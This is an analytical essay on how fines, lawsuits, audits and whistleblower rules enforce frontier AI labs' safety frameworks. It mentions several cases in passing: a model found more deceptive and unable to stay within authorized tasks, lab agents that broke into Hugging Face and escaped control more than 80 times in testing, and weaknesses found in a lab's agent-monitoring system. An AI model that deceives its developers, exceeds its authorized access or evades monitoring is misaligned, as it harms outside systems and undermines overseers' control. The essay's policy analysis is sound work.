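Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, was the largest revision in which the company did not mark the changes. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of goals that the company calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

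Anthropic explained that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but governments moved slowly. Some safeguards planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone, because a RAND report had judged the strongest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. In return for the looser commitments, it promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

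These reasons are credible because a rule that nobody can follow teaches staff to ignore rules. But a lab that only wanted to keep up with its rivals could give the same reasons, and nobody outside Anthropic had the power to refuse the change. Anthropic was open about the main point but less so about the details. Zhu counted 86 material changes and found that Anthropic's account did not clearly identify 58 of them. One was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

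OpenAI enforced an internal standard in September 2026 when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

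OpenAI had unusual reasons to be careful, though. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, California was investigating, and another failure would have done it far more damage than usual. It also lost fairly little by waiting, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it would have followed its standard without this pressure. Shelving a model in a quiet year, when a rival was about to release its own, would be better evidence that it would.

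### What the laws can fine

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

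SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, covers missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The fine depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's Attorney General, who gains nothing from a model's release, can sue for it.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists the provisions that lawmakers gave up to satisfy opponents, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. Lawmakers also narrowed which incidents developers must report. Losing control of a model now counts only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue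 that it did not have to report it. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, a requirement that California dropped.

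The EU's AI Act carries much larger fines. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, but not for breaking its framework alone. However, providers can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires them to keep a framework and send each update to the Commission's AI Office, so breaking the framework would count against them.

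At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. The Act bases the fine on the previous financial year, however, and Anthropic's revenue was only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A fine imposed in 2026 would probably have a ceiling nearer $170 million. In the example of the $26 million test, the chance of a maximum fine that would deter the lab is

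| Maximum fine | Chance of a penalty needed |
|---|---|
| $1 million (California, one violation) | No chance is high enough |
| $170 million (EU, at Anthropic's 2025 rate) | 15% |
| $2 billion (EU, at Anthropic's 2026 rate) | 1.3% |

California could reach $26 million in penalties by counting 26 violations, for instance one for each day or each missing safeguard, but the penalty section does not define how to count violations.

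### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place. If the group was right, OpenAI had broken SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect.

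Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and required the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had included this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its indirect tests and internal experts found no such autonomy, although OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

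Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out autonomy, because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public ruling, fine or lawsuit over the release appears to have followed.

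OpenAI's interpretation may well be what its staff meant when they wrote the rule. But publishing it for the first time alongside the model it exempts has the same effect as revising the rule at the last minute. The rule also depends on something the lab cannot measure, so two fair judges who agreed on its wording could still disagree about how it applies to the model. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by publishing its interpretation months earlier, along with the test score that would trigger the safeguards.

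Many AI companies' safety frameworks contain vague commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so more precise promises are possible.

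SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but the clause on failing to follow a framework contains no such exception. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework could therefore still violate the law, which gives labs a reason to write their frameworks clearly.

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a simpler accusation. It claimed that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone can check whether a document is on a website, so this charge should be much easier to prove or refute.

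### What reputation, contracts and investigations add

A breach can cost a lab more than the fine. Suppose an official finding that the example lab broke its framework led customers to move 1% of one quarter's business elsewhere, or $170 million. Even with California's $1 million fine, a 15% chance of that finding would now deter the lab from skipping the test. Nearly all of the loss would depend on the official finding, because customers have little to react to while a watchdog and a company disagree about what a sentence means. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute never got past that kind of disagreement.

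Contracts can turn a promise into something another party can enforce. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework alone, but presumably not an agreement with the state. Large customers could ask for something similar. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments require audits of the labs they buy from, especially for health and defense.

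Investigations can take up a lab's time, require it to hand over documents and limit how it runs tests. In August 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests behind the break-in until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). At the end of September, California served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

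The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on November 16. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified.

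The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The older laws may be more useful. The unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of people misled, so a company with millions of users could owe far more than under SB 53. The state also wants a court order against risky testing. An order that delayed one model by a month would cost the example lab more than $100 million.

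The suit may also lead labs to disclose less. The complaint cites OpenAI's admission to the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Another lab might conclude it should count such incidents less carefully. Regulators could reduce that incentive by offering leniency to labs that report themselves, as a firm can do for its staff.

Federal and European authorities have also begun inquiries. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that the company said the inquiry could bring significant costs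 and changes to how it designs models. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

These inquiries mainly concern agents that attacked outside systems. Skipping a safeguard without causing harm would probably not have led to any of them, so they raise the expected penalty for a visible disaster much more than the expected penalty for breaking a safety framework.

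### How outsiders could find a breach

One way to catch harmless breaches is a compliance review, in which an independent party checks whether a lab is following its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argues that such reviews can increase compliance and reassure outsiders, but can also cost money, expose secrets and damage reputations. A lab may fear the damage to its reputation most, but the prospect of that damage is what deters breaches. If a review finds a breach and only the lab's leaders learn of it, the people who gained from the breach again decide whether to penalize it.

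Audits can go further by checking a lab's factual claims and comparing its practices with the law and with other companies. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and rules to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has some of the same reasons to overlook violations as the lab's own managers.

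Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance of proving a breach at the example lab, and an annual audit raises that chance to 40%. With $171 million at stake in fines and lost business, the expected cost of skipping the test rises from about $9 million to $68 million, well above the $26 million that the lab saves. But if the lab has quietly weakened a commitment, an audit that only compares practice with the current text will pass the weaker practice, so auditors should also compare each framework with its previous version.

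Embedded assessors work inside a lab with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two trials by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access data from the relevant systems, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

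The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, and Anthropic's head has promised a continuing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a right for the lab to redact secrets but not unflattering findings. They also recommend that serious unresolved problems be referred to the board and, as the practice matures, to the government. Nuclear regulators and bank examiners already work on site, but under legal powers. A lab that hosts assessors voluntarily can narrow or end their access, so an assessor who finds a serious breach may risk losing it.

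Whistleblowers can report problems that outside inspectors would not think to ask about. SB 53 protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Lawmakers removed contractors from this protection, and it does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. California's general whistleblower law may protect other employees, because it covers reports of lawbreaking to the authorities and SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to break its own framework.

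Legal protection reduces what an employee loses if she is dismissed, but it doesn't prevent the dismissal. The engineer who would report a skipped test only if she thought the chance of dismissal was below 1% would report it at any chance below 2% if she expected to recover half her loss in court. She still wouldn't report it if she thought the chance was 5%, and an anonymous route to the Attorney General would probably help her more.

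### Safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise that someone who meets certain conditions will not face a particular penalty. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for auditors and safety researchers, so that a lab could not threaten them with legal action for testing its systems in good faith. It would raise the chance of detecting violations without weakening deterrence much, provided it did not shield researchers who caused harm carelessly. The policy has not been tested.

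A safe harbor would reduce the penalty for any lab that had passed an audit. Its value to the lab depends on the penalty it removes. A lab would not buy a $5 million audit for protection from a single $1 million fine, but it would for protection from a 1% chance of a $2 billion fine, because that protection is worth $20 million. Safe harbors therefore can't make up for small fines. They also give a lab that has passed a lenient audit less to fear from a breach the auditor missed. Limiting the protection to what the auditor examined, and withdrawing it if the lab misled her, would preserve most of the deterrent.

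### Whether labs will promise less

A lab can avoid penalties for breaking a safety commitment by not making the commitment. Suppose publicly committing to run a particular test earns a lab goodwill worth $3 million, and the lab sees a 10% chance that it will break the commitment and be fined. If the fine is $1 million, the expected cost is $100,000, so the lab makes the commitment. If the fine is $100 million, the expected cost is $10 million, so the lab makes no public commitment and either runs the test as an internal practice or drops it.

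Some testimony suggests that labs think this way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum defending Anthropic's revision, argues that critics should judge each change on its merits. Its writer would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought about future changes the way the critics do. He was writing about criticism, but a fine adds to the same worry. Anthropic now also addresses its legal duties in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, while the more ambitious roadmap remains nonbinding. A company can sensibly keep its ambitions separate from its obligations, but doing so also limits what a regulator can enforce.

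The record so far doesn't show labs rushing to promise less because of SB 53. In Zhu's data, weakenings made up 78% of the changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before the law took effect and 72% in those completed afterward. With three revisions before and five after, the difference means little, and labs may have weakened their frameworks early because they knew the law was coming. SB 53's fines, which are too small to make labs keep their commitments, may also be too small to discourage labs from making them.

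Raising the fine alone would therefore be risky in California, where the law requires a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk but sets no standard for doing so. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law amounts to adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. The EU's code of practice specifies what a framework must cover, so a lab that has signed it can't avoid a large fine by promising almost nothing. A state that wanted higher fines could first set a minimum, such as a dangerous-capability test before every major release, and apply the higher fines only to breaches of that minimum. Labs could then promise more than the minimum and face only the lower fines if they broke those extra promises.
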